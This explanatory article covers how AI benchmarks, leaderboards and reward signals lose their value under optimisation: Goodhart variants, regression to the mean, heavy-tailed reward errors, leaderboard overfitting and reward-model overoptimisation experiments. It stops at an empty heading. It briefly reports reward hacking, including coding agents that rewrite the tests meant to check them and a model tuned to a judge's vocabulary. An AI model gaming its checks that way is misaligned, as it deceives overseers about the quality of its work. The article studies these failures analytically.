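# How Favoured Benchmarks and Reward Signals in AI Lose Their Dominance, and Whether Capability Gains Last

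## Metrics, leaderboards and reward signals: what it means for one to lead

People who build AI models need numbers to judge whether one version is better than another. Some of these numbers come from tests on a finished model, such as a set of coding problems or a vote among users. Others are used during training to push the model towards whatever earns a high score. At any time, a few measures matter far more than the rest. Companies quote them when they release a model, journalists report who is ahead on them, and research groups use them to choose projects. The favourites change, sometimes within months. When one falls out of use, the models that did well on it may still have the skill it was meant to track, or they may only have learned to score well on it.

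### Benchmarks, leaderboards, reward signals and proxies

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that experts in fields from biology to engineering wrote and reviewed. The model works in a terminal, the text window where a programmer types commands, and each task has its own automatic tests to check the result. Some scoring rules are less mechanical. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue from a company that tests models, also lists FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks from real open-source software projects and scores a model's change on whether a project's maintainer would accept it.

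A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, by benchmark scores or by votes. On the website Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the site ranks models using a statistical model, Bradley–Terry, that takes the strength of opponents into account. A simple average of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Each AI model gets a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on about 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527, seven points above the next model. On the usual scale for such ratings, seven points means that voters who see both models and don't call a tie will prefer the leader about 51 times in 100.

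A reward signal is the number that training by reinforcement learning pushes a model to increase. Suppose a developer wants a model to write better programs and gives a reward of 1 when a program passes some automatic tests and 0 when it fails. The model writes eight programs for the same task and two of them pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the passing programs beat the average by 0.75 and the failing ones fall short by 0.25. The training algorithm then nudges the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour) so that the two passing programs become more probable and the other six less. In symbols, for a prompt *x* and an output *y* with reward *R*, the weights move along

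(*R* − *b*) ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*),

averaged over the attempts, where *b* is the average reward, *p* is the probability that the model gives to the output, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. Over thousands of tasks these nudges add up. Notice that the reward appears in the formula and the reason for it does not. A correct program and one that merely recognises the test inputs get the same push.

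All of these numbers are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something nobody can measure directly, such as how useful a model is. A proxy can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. Arena also rates agents (models that carry out longer tasks with tools), and one of the ratings is a "steerability" score. Until 30 September 2026, that score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, while getting things right the first time earned no credit.

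The same metric can also be used for several purposes. A developer who trains ten versions of a model, runs them all on a benchmark and releases the one that scores highest has optimised for that benchmark, even if it wasn't used in training.

### Three things people call a lead

"Leading" can mean that a metric dominates, so that everyone reports it or trains on it, that a model ranks first on the metric, or that the model is better than its rivals at whatever the metric should track. It is more common than one might expect for only one or two of these to be true.

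A metric, leaderboard or reward signal is dominant when it holds the field's attention. In 2025 Singh and colleagues described Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, as the de facto standard for comparing generative models, with great influence on the press, the industry and academia. Attention can move elsewhere while every model stays as good as it was. On 4 September 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. The test had saturated, meaning that the top models all scored too close to its ceiling for it to separate them.

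A model can also lose first place without getting worse. In early September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Arena's overall ranking with 1,507 points, give or take 5, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest on a Chinese technology site. By 22 November it was sixth with 1,504, a change smaller than the margin of error. It fell because the competition had changed, above all with three new Gemini models from Google. OpenAI's GPT-4 is an older and starker example. It topped the research group Epoch AI's combined index of model capability for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since; the runner-up, OpenAI's o1, led for a little over three months. The original GPT-4 now ranks 307th on Arena, though it can still do everything it could in 2023.

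A model can also keep first place while most of its advantage disappears. On 17 July 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5 had led the Intelligence Index since 9 June, but that its lead had shrunk from four points to one as OpenAI, Meta and others released new models. A model can also lose first place to a rival that is no better. In mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon entered Arena at the top, four points above an older Gemini model. The margin of error was ten points either way, so IT之家 treated the two as tied. A developer who tests many variants in private and publishes only the best can also take first place without a better model, because the published variant will tend to be a lucky one.

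Which model leads also depends on the metric. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 moved past Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Intelligence Index with 65. On Arena's text ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon was first and Fable 5.2 eighth, but Fable 5.2 was first on Arena's separate ranking for web development. These rankings can differ without any of them being wrong. The text ranking records which answers people like in everyday chat, while the index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. A model's advantage is always at particular tasks, so "the best model" may have no meaning unless a task is specified.

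### Cumulative and mean-reverting change

To ask whether gains last, it helps to picture a series. Let *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and so on be the ability of the best available model at some kind of task, measured every few months. The series is mean-reverting if it tends to return to a fixed level μ:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = μ + φ(*A*ₜ − μ) + *e*ₜ, with φ between 0 and 1,

where *e*ₜ is whatever new gain or loss arrives in that period. If φ is 0.5, a gain of 8 points is worth 4 one period later, then 2, then 1. The series is cumulative if *A*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₜ + *e*ₜ. The 8 points are then still there next year, and the next improvement comes on top of them. (Strictly, this equation only says that gains persist. "Cumulative" in the full sense adds that later gains build on earlier ones, as when a model that has learned to write working code can go on to learn to run experiments with it.) The same two patterns can describe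 a single model as it passes through stages of training, since practice on a new task may or may not wear away an old skill.

A lead is the gap between one developer's best model and the best of its rivals' models, and it can repeatedly shrink towards zero while ability keeps climbing. Something like this seems to have happened since GPT-4. Leads on Epoch AI's index have been short, yet scores on it rose from 150 for GPT-5, from August 2025, to 161 for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Short leads may only mean that rivals catch up quickly, and they don't show that any ability was lost.

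### What a score is made of

A model's score on a test can be split into three parts:

score = ability + metric-specific gain + noise.

Ability is what the test should measure. Metric-specific gain is anything that raises the score on this test but not on others, such as having seen the questions in training or having learned a style that the judge rates highly. Noise is luck in which answers the model gives and which questions the test's writers chose.

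In this example with invented numbers, two models take an old test that their developers have known for a year, then a new test of the same kind and difficulty.

| | Ability | Metric-specific gain | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, old test | 70 | 8 | +3 | 81 |
| Model Y, old test | 72 | 1 | −1 | 72 |
| Model X, new test | 70 | 0 | −1 | 69 |
| Model Y, new test | 72 | 0 | +1 | 73 |

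On a new test, Model X drops 12 points and loses first place, though its ability has not changed. Eight of those points were specific to the old test and four were luck. X was never the better model, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that it had got worse or that the new test was unfair to it.

Running X on the old test many times would average out the luck in its answers, but the luck in the choice of questions would remain because the questions stay the same. The metric-specific gain would also remain, and detecting either one requires fresh questions.

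The example assumes that both tests are equally hard, but real replacements seldom are. In early August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 63. On 27 October, the company launched version 5 of the index, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 58. Artificial Analysis had swapped in harder material between those dates, so the fall in the top score doesn't measure a change in ability. Comparing the gaps between models removes the effect of any change that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

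But version 5 also widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one (a model whose weights anyone can download), from 3 points to 12. Sixty per cent of the new index rests on private test sets or held-out answers, which developers can't easily train on. The wider gap is consistent with three explanations. The open-weight models may have had a larger metric-specific gain on the old public tests, those tests may have hidden an existing difference by squeezing strong models together near the ceiling, or the new mix of tasks may suit the closed models better.

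Training on a metric's own kind of material can raise scores substantially. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. They treat this as a sign that developers with more Arena data can overfit to the leaderboard. It's less clear how much of the improvement is metric-specific, since a model that answers typical Arena prompts better is, to some extent, better at chat. The division between ability and metric-specific gain depends on what the metric was meant to track.

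### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about turning measures into targets comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the growth of some measure of the money supply. Each country chose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short encyclopedia entry, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that by 1975 many of the relationships between money measures and national income had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom of those years would have disturbed them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

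At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Strathern was restating a formulation by Keith Hoskin and applied it to examinations, arguing that the more people come to expect good results, the less the results distinguish one student from another.

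Goodhart's explanation is mostly about incentives. People change their behaviour to meet a target, and the authorities who set it like to report success. Luck could also explain part of what he saw. A central bank that picks the measure with the best record will tend to pick one whose record was partly luck, and the luck won't repeat. The chosen measures would then deteriorate most even if nobody changed their behaviour. If luck were the only cause, though, they should look like the other measures afterwards. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, cites 1985 work by Andersen on a range of developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure of money related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones, which suggests that people did respond to the targeting.

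Strathern's wording is blunter than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency. Neither version implies that what is being measured gets worse. Students who cram for an exam may learn a lot, even as the exam gets worse at ranking them. Similarly, a benchmark can stop being informative while the ability it once tracked keeps improving.

### What would count as evidence

If gains on favoured measures are transient, scores should fall on fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty, and fall most for the models whose developers tuned hardest for the original questions. As training keeps raising a reward, a more trusted score not used in training should level off or start to drop. Today's models should also do worse on long-retired benchmarks than the models that once led them, because developers now train for something else.

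If gains are cumulative, today's models should still pass those retired tests, including those no one has targeted for years. Rankings should stay mostly the same when private questions replace public ones. Scores on tests with little in common should rise together, since a real improvement should also raise scores on tests that no one was targeting.

Much of what makes the news is compatible with both accounts, including a benchmark going out of fashion, a model losing first place and an index dropping after a change of tests. Different accounts may also be right for different parts of the same score. In the worked example, Model X lost 8 points as soon as the test changed but kept the other 70.

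## Theory: why strong selection on one measure weakens it

Choosing the model with the highest score selects for ability, metric-specific gains and luck. Mild selection usually helps. Theorists have identified some conditions under which stronger selection keeps helping and others under which it becomes useless or harmful.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several different failures, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four of them.

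In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for a high error. A developer who releases the best-scoring of several versions has probably picked one whose score was partly luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a text on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player.

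In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike any in which people had checked the proxy. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known AI case, in which a program learned to maximise its points in a boat-racing game. Points are presumably a fair sign of progress for a player who is trying to finish the race, but the program's boat ignored the track and spun in circles collecting bonus items. Reward models, which learn from human or AI preferences to score outputs, have a similar weakness. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how strong training pushes a model towards unusual answers, of which the reward model saw few examples. Superficial features can dominate the scores of such answers.

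In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that changing a model's prompt in a production system raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt had the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

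In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals reacts to the metric. A leaderboard's operator wants an accurate ranking, but each developer wants first place, so developers have a reason to look for the easiest way to raise their rank. The model can also be the adversary. The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak to act this way in 2022, but Wang and colleagues now list coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

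These failures often occur together. An answer that is a little too long may be a causal failure, and one longer than anything in the reward model's training data may also be an extremal failure.

### Regression to the mean

The regressional case is simple enough to solve exactly. Let *T* be a model's true quality, *E* the error and *S* = *T* + *E* the score, all measured from the average. Suppose that *T* and *E* are normally distributed and independent of each other. Then, for a model that scored *s*,

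expected *T* = *s* × var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*E*)),

where var is the variance, a measure of spread.

If *b* is this fraction, then *T* − *bS* is the part of quality that the score leaves unexplained. Its covariance with *S* is var(*T*) − *b*(var(*T*) + var(*E*)), which is zero because *b* = var(*T*)/(var(*T*) + var(*E*)). Two jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the unexplained part averages zero at every score, and the expected quality at a score of *s* is *bs*.

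Suppose that true quality has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25. The fraction is then 1/1.25, or 0.8, so a model that scored 2 above average has an expected quality of 1.6 above average. The same fraction applies to the gap between two models, because subtracting one model from the other doubles both variances. A proxy lead of 2 therefore implies an expected true lead of 1.6, with the other 0.4 expected to come from error.

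If the developer runs the model again on fresh questions, the new errors average zero and the expected score is 1.6. This drop is regression to the mean, and it happens even though the model's ability never changed. It is easy to confuse with the mean-reverting ability described in the previous section, because the first retest can look identical in both cases:

| | First test | Second test | Third test | Fourth test |
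|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ability, lucky first score | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Ability that loses a fifth each period | 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

At least three tests are needed to tell them apart. A single fall on retesting therefore doesn't show that an ability is fading.

Under these assumptions, stronger selection also remains worthwhile. The highest-scoring of 10 randomly drawn models would have an average score of about 1.72 and an average true quality of about 1.38. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, those averages would be about 3.62 and 2.90. True quality roughly doubles, as does the gap between score and quality.

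The fraction also depends on how much the candidates differ. If the variance of true quality were only 0.25, equal to the error variance, half of any lead would be luck. A lead of a given size is therefore weaker evidence when models are closely matched, as they usually are at the top of a mature leaderboard.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that this kind of error "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". Both claims are right. Anyone who knows the variances can multiply a score by 0.8 to get an unbiased estimate. But if every model's score is equally noisy, this leaves the ranking unchanged, so the developer still picks the same lucky model.

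### When errors have heavy tails

The result above depends on normal errors rarely being extreme. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of selection depends critically on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They call the effect weak Goodhart when over-optimising the metric is useless for the true goal, and strong Goodhart when it is harmful.

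Suppose that quality and error are both normal with variance 1, and someone selects an answer with a score of 10. That score could come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or from a quality of 0 and an error of 10. The probability density of the first combination is proportional to e⁻²⁵ and that of the second to e⁻⁵⁰, which is about 70 billion times smaller. High-scoring answers therefore tend to have both high quality and large positive errors.

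If the error has a heavy tail, so that the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, doubling the error makes it only eight times rarer. About one answer in a million will have an error above 100. Quality is normally distributed, so even a quality of 10 is far rarer. Almost every answer that scores 100 is therefore an ordinary answer with a huge error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that as the required score rises, the expected quality of the selected answers falls back to the average of unselected ones, provided that the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no ceiling, expected quality rises without limit.

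Developers often try to contain reward errors with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting model. If the starting model gives output *y* the probability *q*(*y*) and the trained model gives it *p*(*y*), the divergence is the sum of *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) over all outputs. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence,

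where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model which stays close to its starting point also stays where the reward is accurate.

Kwa and colleagues show why a penalty on KL divergence can fail. Suppose that the starting model's chance of earning a reward above *x* is 1/*x*³, and that training makes one answer in 1,000 earn more than 10,000 while leaving the rest unchanged. The average reward rises by at least 10. The starting model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving such an answer, so the KL divergence is only about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02. If training instead makes one answer in 100,000 earn more than a million, the average reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. In both cases, users would notice no improvement because all the other answers are the same as before. If the starting model's rewards had a normal tail, the first change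 would produce a divergence of about 50,000, and any sensible penalty would prevent it.

Kwa and colleagues investigated whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors by using two open models to score tens of thousands of texts, some of them random strings and some from a chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked close to normal, though one was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring for the two models, although no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of possible strings.

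The same paper proves that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps raising true quality, again assuming that quality has no ceiling. But experiments on small reward models have found that quality eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors are not independent of quality. In their example, a judge is right on average at every level of quality and always right about very good and very bad answers, but erratic about middling ones. If the erratic errors spread more widely than true quality does, the highest scores will mostly go to middling answers that the judge happened to overrate, and stronger selection will pick more of them.

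A reward with an upper limit avoids the heavy-tail problem. The pass-or-fail reward for code described earlier cannot exceed 1, so no single answer can dominate the average. It can still be more error-prone for some kinds of answer than others, such as programs that work only on the test inputs. Limits can also have drawbacks. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

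### How much selection a proxy can support

A proxy based on limited data can only support so much selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the training of a language model as a choice among many possible answers whose true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ. The developer can't see those rewards and has only *M* comparisons, each recording which of two answers someone preferred. If *K* is the most KL divergence the developer allows and *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, then the average gain in true reward is at most

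σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The bound holds for any way of using the data. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of at most 5.9, according to a general result that Wahi quotes. At that divergence, the formula allows a gain of up to 3.4σ, close to the average gain of 3.2σ from using a perfect proxy to choose the best of 1,000 normal draws.

The data requirement grows very quickly. If one answer in a thousand suits a given prompt, about 180,000 comparisons are enough to raise the data limit to 3.4σ. Doubling that limit would take roughly nine trillion comparisons and four times the divergence budget. These numbers come from a stylised model, and real answers resemble each other in ways that let a reward model generalise. But the bound shows that a proxy's score can keep rising long after the proxy stops distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

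### Which proxies are safe to optimise

A proxy's errors cause trouble only when they differ between the things being compared. Wahi's example of a harmless error is a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. If a judge adds 5 points to every answer, every score is wrong, but the best answer still scores highest, so even the strongest selection on those scores picks the right answer.

Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing what to do, so a language model is a policy. Let *J*(π) be the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

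*J*ₚᵣₒₓᵧ(π) < *J*ₚᵣₒₓᵧ(π′) but *J*ₜᵣᵤₑ(π) > *J*ₜᵣᵤₑ(π′).

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom looks safer, because as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, no plan scores higher than another while cleaning fewer rooms.

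But the robot might also act at random. If it cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing, it averages a proxy reward of 1.2 and 1.2 rooms cleaned. A robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen gets a proxy reward of only 1 but cleans two rooms. Allowing random behaviour therefore makes the seemingly safe proxy hackable, because a robot can increase its proxy reward while cleaning fewer rooms on average.

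Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The same is true among policies that already score close to the maximum, since small changes are possible there too.

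If the list of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, an informative unhackable proxy always exists that isn't just a copy of the true ranking. A developer choosing among ten finished models has such a list, whereas one training a model by many small changes is much closer to the restrictive case. This is a reason to worry more about reward signals than about benchmarks that developers use only to compare finished models. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and a developer has no easy way to tell whether a particular benchmark is one.

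The definition is also very strict, as its authors acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is that it undervalues some brilliant behaviour that training would never find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. "Hackable" therefore means that a harmful improvement in the score is possible, even if training never reaches it.

### Wearing out a test set

A test can also lose its value because people keep using it. Suppose a benchmark has *n* secret questions drawn at random from a large pool, and its operator scores *k* models that developers chose in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one model's score differs from its true accuracy on the pool by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²*n*). The chance that any of the *k* scores is that far off is at most *k* times that bound. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) explains that the worst error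 therefore grows only as √(log *k* / *n*). With 1,000 questions and 95 per cent confidence, all the scores will be within 6.4 percentage points of the truth for 100 models, and within 8.0 points for 10,000 models.

This guarantee fails when developers use earlier scores to design later submissions. For example, a participant could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get a score for each set. By chance, some will score slightly above 50 per cent and some slightly below. The participant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50 per cent, so that all the sets are now slightly better than chance on this test, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will score about 79 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for the best single set.

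On new questions, the same method of guessing would be right half the time. Each set of guesses beat chance by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, and pooling *k* of them multiplies that advantage by about √*k*, so the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*). A developer who makes hundreds of small changes and keeps those that raise the score is doing something similar, even without guessing at random.

In 2015 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a way for leaderboards to limit this. The operator sets a step size η and publishes a new score only when a submission beats the best published score by more than η. Otherwise the participant sees only the old best score. In the example above, the random guesses would almost never beat the previous best by a reasonable step, so the participant couldn't tell which sets to reverse.

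The Ladder aims to keep one number accurate, namely the true performance of the best submission so far. It guarantees that, with high probability, the error in this number grows no faster than

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

The note *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions* sketches the proof. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the operator can publish at most about 1/η improvements. Participants learn only when these occurred and what the new scores were, which amounts to about (1/η) log(*k*/η) bits. This limits how many different submissions a fixed strategy could produce, and Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the error for all of them at once. A larger step leaks less information but hides more real progress, and balancing the two effects gives the cube root.

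Since *k* appears only inside a logarithm, even a very long competition raises the error bound only slightly. But because of the cube root, the bound falls slowly as questions are added. Leaving out an unknown constant, the formula gives an error of about 3 percentage points for a million questions and 1,000 submissions, but 24 points for 1,000 questions and the same number of submissions. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the Ladder may do much better in practice, but the guarantee offers little assurance for AI benchmarks with only a few hundred tasks. Hardt later showed that adding random noise to the comparisons and published scores reduces the error to roughly *n*^(−0.4), and he constructed an attack that badly biases the original Ladder but not the noisy version.

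The Ladder protects only against information that leaks through scores. If the questions themselves end up in a model's training data, it does nothing.

### Real tests and changing metrics

The theorems don't establish how large these effects are in practice. Applying the formula for regression to the mean requires the variances of quality and error, which nobody knows in advance, and the results on repeated testing describe the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public rankings in over one hundred machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. This may be because participants mostly build on submissions that clearly beat the previous best and ignore the rest, which leaks far less information than the attack with random guesses.

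It's also unclear whether changing metrics solves these problems. New secret questions help, and so does a new metric whose errors are unrelated to the old one's. But if both metrics rely on AI judges that overrate long answers, a model that gained by writing at length may keep its advantage. Wang and colleagues warn that when developers repeatedly update models and evaluators in response to each other, the two often end up with the same blind spots. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof by Hardt's research group that when developers make a benchmark harder as models improve, progress can still stall after a few rounds.

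## Controlled experiments: training against a reward until quality falls

Theory predicts that quality can fall while a proxy score keeps rising, but not how soon this happens or how much quality is lost. Finding out requires measuring true quality at many points during training. Human raters could do this, but detecting small differences takes many votes. Most experiments therefore replace people with a trusted scorer, usually a larger AI model.

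### The gold-score design

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI set the pattern for these experiments in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to mark the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They held back a tenth of the pairs for checking and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies imitated the gold model from limited data, much as an ordinary reward model imitates human raters.

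The experimenters then optimised a language model against a proxy. The gold model scored the same answers, but its scores were not used in training. As long as both scores rise, optimisation is improving the answers, as measured by the gold model. When the proxy score rises and the gold score falls, the model is overoptimised.

They optimised in two ways, best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, without changing the model's weights. For both methods, they measured how far optimisation had gone by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n*, this is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

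### Two fitted curves

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score closely followed

*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly speaking, α sets how much quality improves at first and β how quickly the proxy's flaws eat into the improvement.

As an example, take best-of-*n* with α = 1 and β = 0.2:

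| Answers to choose from (approx.) | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = α/(2β), or 2.5 here. The curve is very flat near its peak, so going from 150 answers to 22,000 changes almost nothing. The gain would vanish only at *d* = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. With these numbers, a developer who overdoes best-of-*n* mostly wastes computing power.

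Reinforcement learning can do more damage. Quality peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting level at e times that distance. Since *d* grows roughly in proportion to training time, a run that continued for about 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak would lose its whole gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the gold score at any KL distance and acted only like early stopping, though this may depend on the training settings.

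They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. They also argue that regression to the mean alone can't explain the fall, because with well-behaved errors it would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it.

The effect also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, using GPT-4's judgements of the models' summaries as the gold score. Quality again rose and then fell. With loose limits on KL divergence, the best results often came after only a quarter of the training data. Gao's formula for reinforcement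 learning fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues got better results with more comparisons, but they couldn't find a clean rule for the size of the improvement. Aouad and colleagues have proposed one, based on their bound from the theory section. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the achievable gain grows as √min(log *M*, *K*). Their proof establishes two separate limits, and the lower one applies.

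The limit from *K* starts with a model that chooses answers without knowing their true rewards, which are normal with standard deviation σ. For any positive number *t*, a standard inequality from information theory bounds *t* times the average gain by *K* plus the logarithm of the starting model's average of e^(*t* × (reward − mean)). For normal rewards that logarithm is *t*²σ²/2. Dividing by *t* gives

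gain ≤ *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

*M* limits the achievable quality because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. The data contain no information about other answers, so a developer who picks an answer outside that set can expect only average quality. At best, the developer can use the data to find the best of the 2*M* answers that suits the prompt. If a share *p* of answers suits it, there are about 2*pM* candidates, and the best of *N* normal draws beats the average by at most σ√(2 log *N*). Adding 1 to the count covers the case in which none of the 2*M* answers suits the prompt, and gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

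Aouad and colleagues tested the part of this law about data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which made 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, training each size on datasets of 600 or more comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the number of candidates, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked on new prompts.

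With error-free labels, a straight line in √log *M* explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in those peaks. With random noise that changed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95 or 96 per cent. A straight line in *M* explained only 57 per cent for the smallest proxy. But for that proxy, log *M* without the square root did almost as well as √log *M* (99.0 per cent against 99.2), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

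The law implies that developers should stop optimising when divergence reaches about log(*pM*), because going further brings no gain and risks a decline. In best-of-*n*, where *K* is close to log *n* − 1, twice as many comparisons can therefore support about twice as many candidates. If KL divergence grows with the square of the number of training steps, as Gao and colleagues observed, the useful length of a training run grows only as √log *M*. Ignoring *p*, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then allow about 40 per cent more steps. This is a rough extrapolation, because Aouad and colleagues selected among finished answers and trained no language model against their proxies. It does suggest that a reward becomes less useful the harder developers optimise against it, even if they introduced it recently.

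### Rubric rewards

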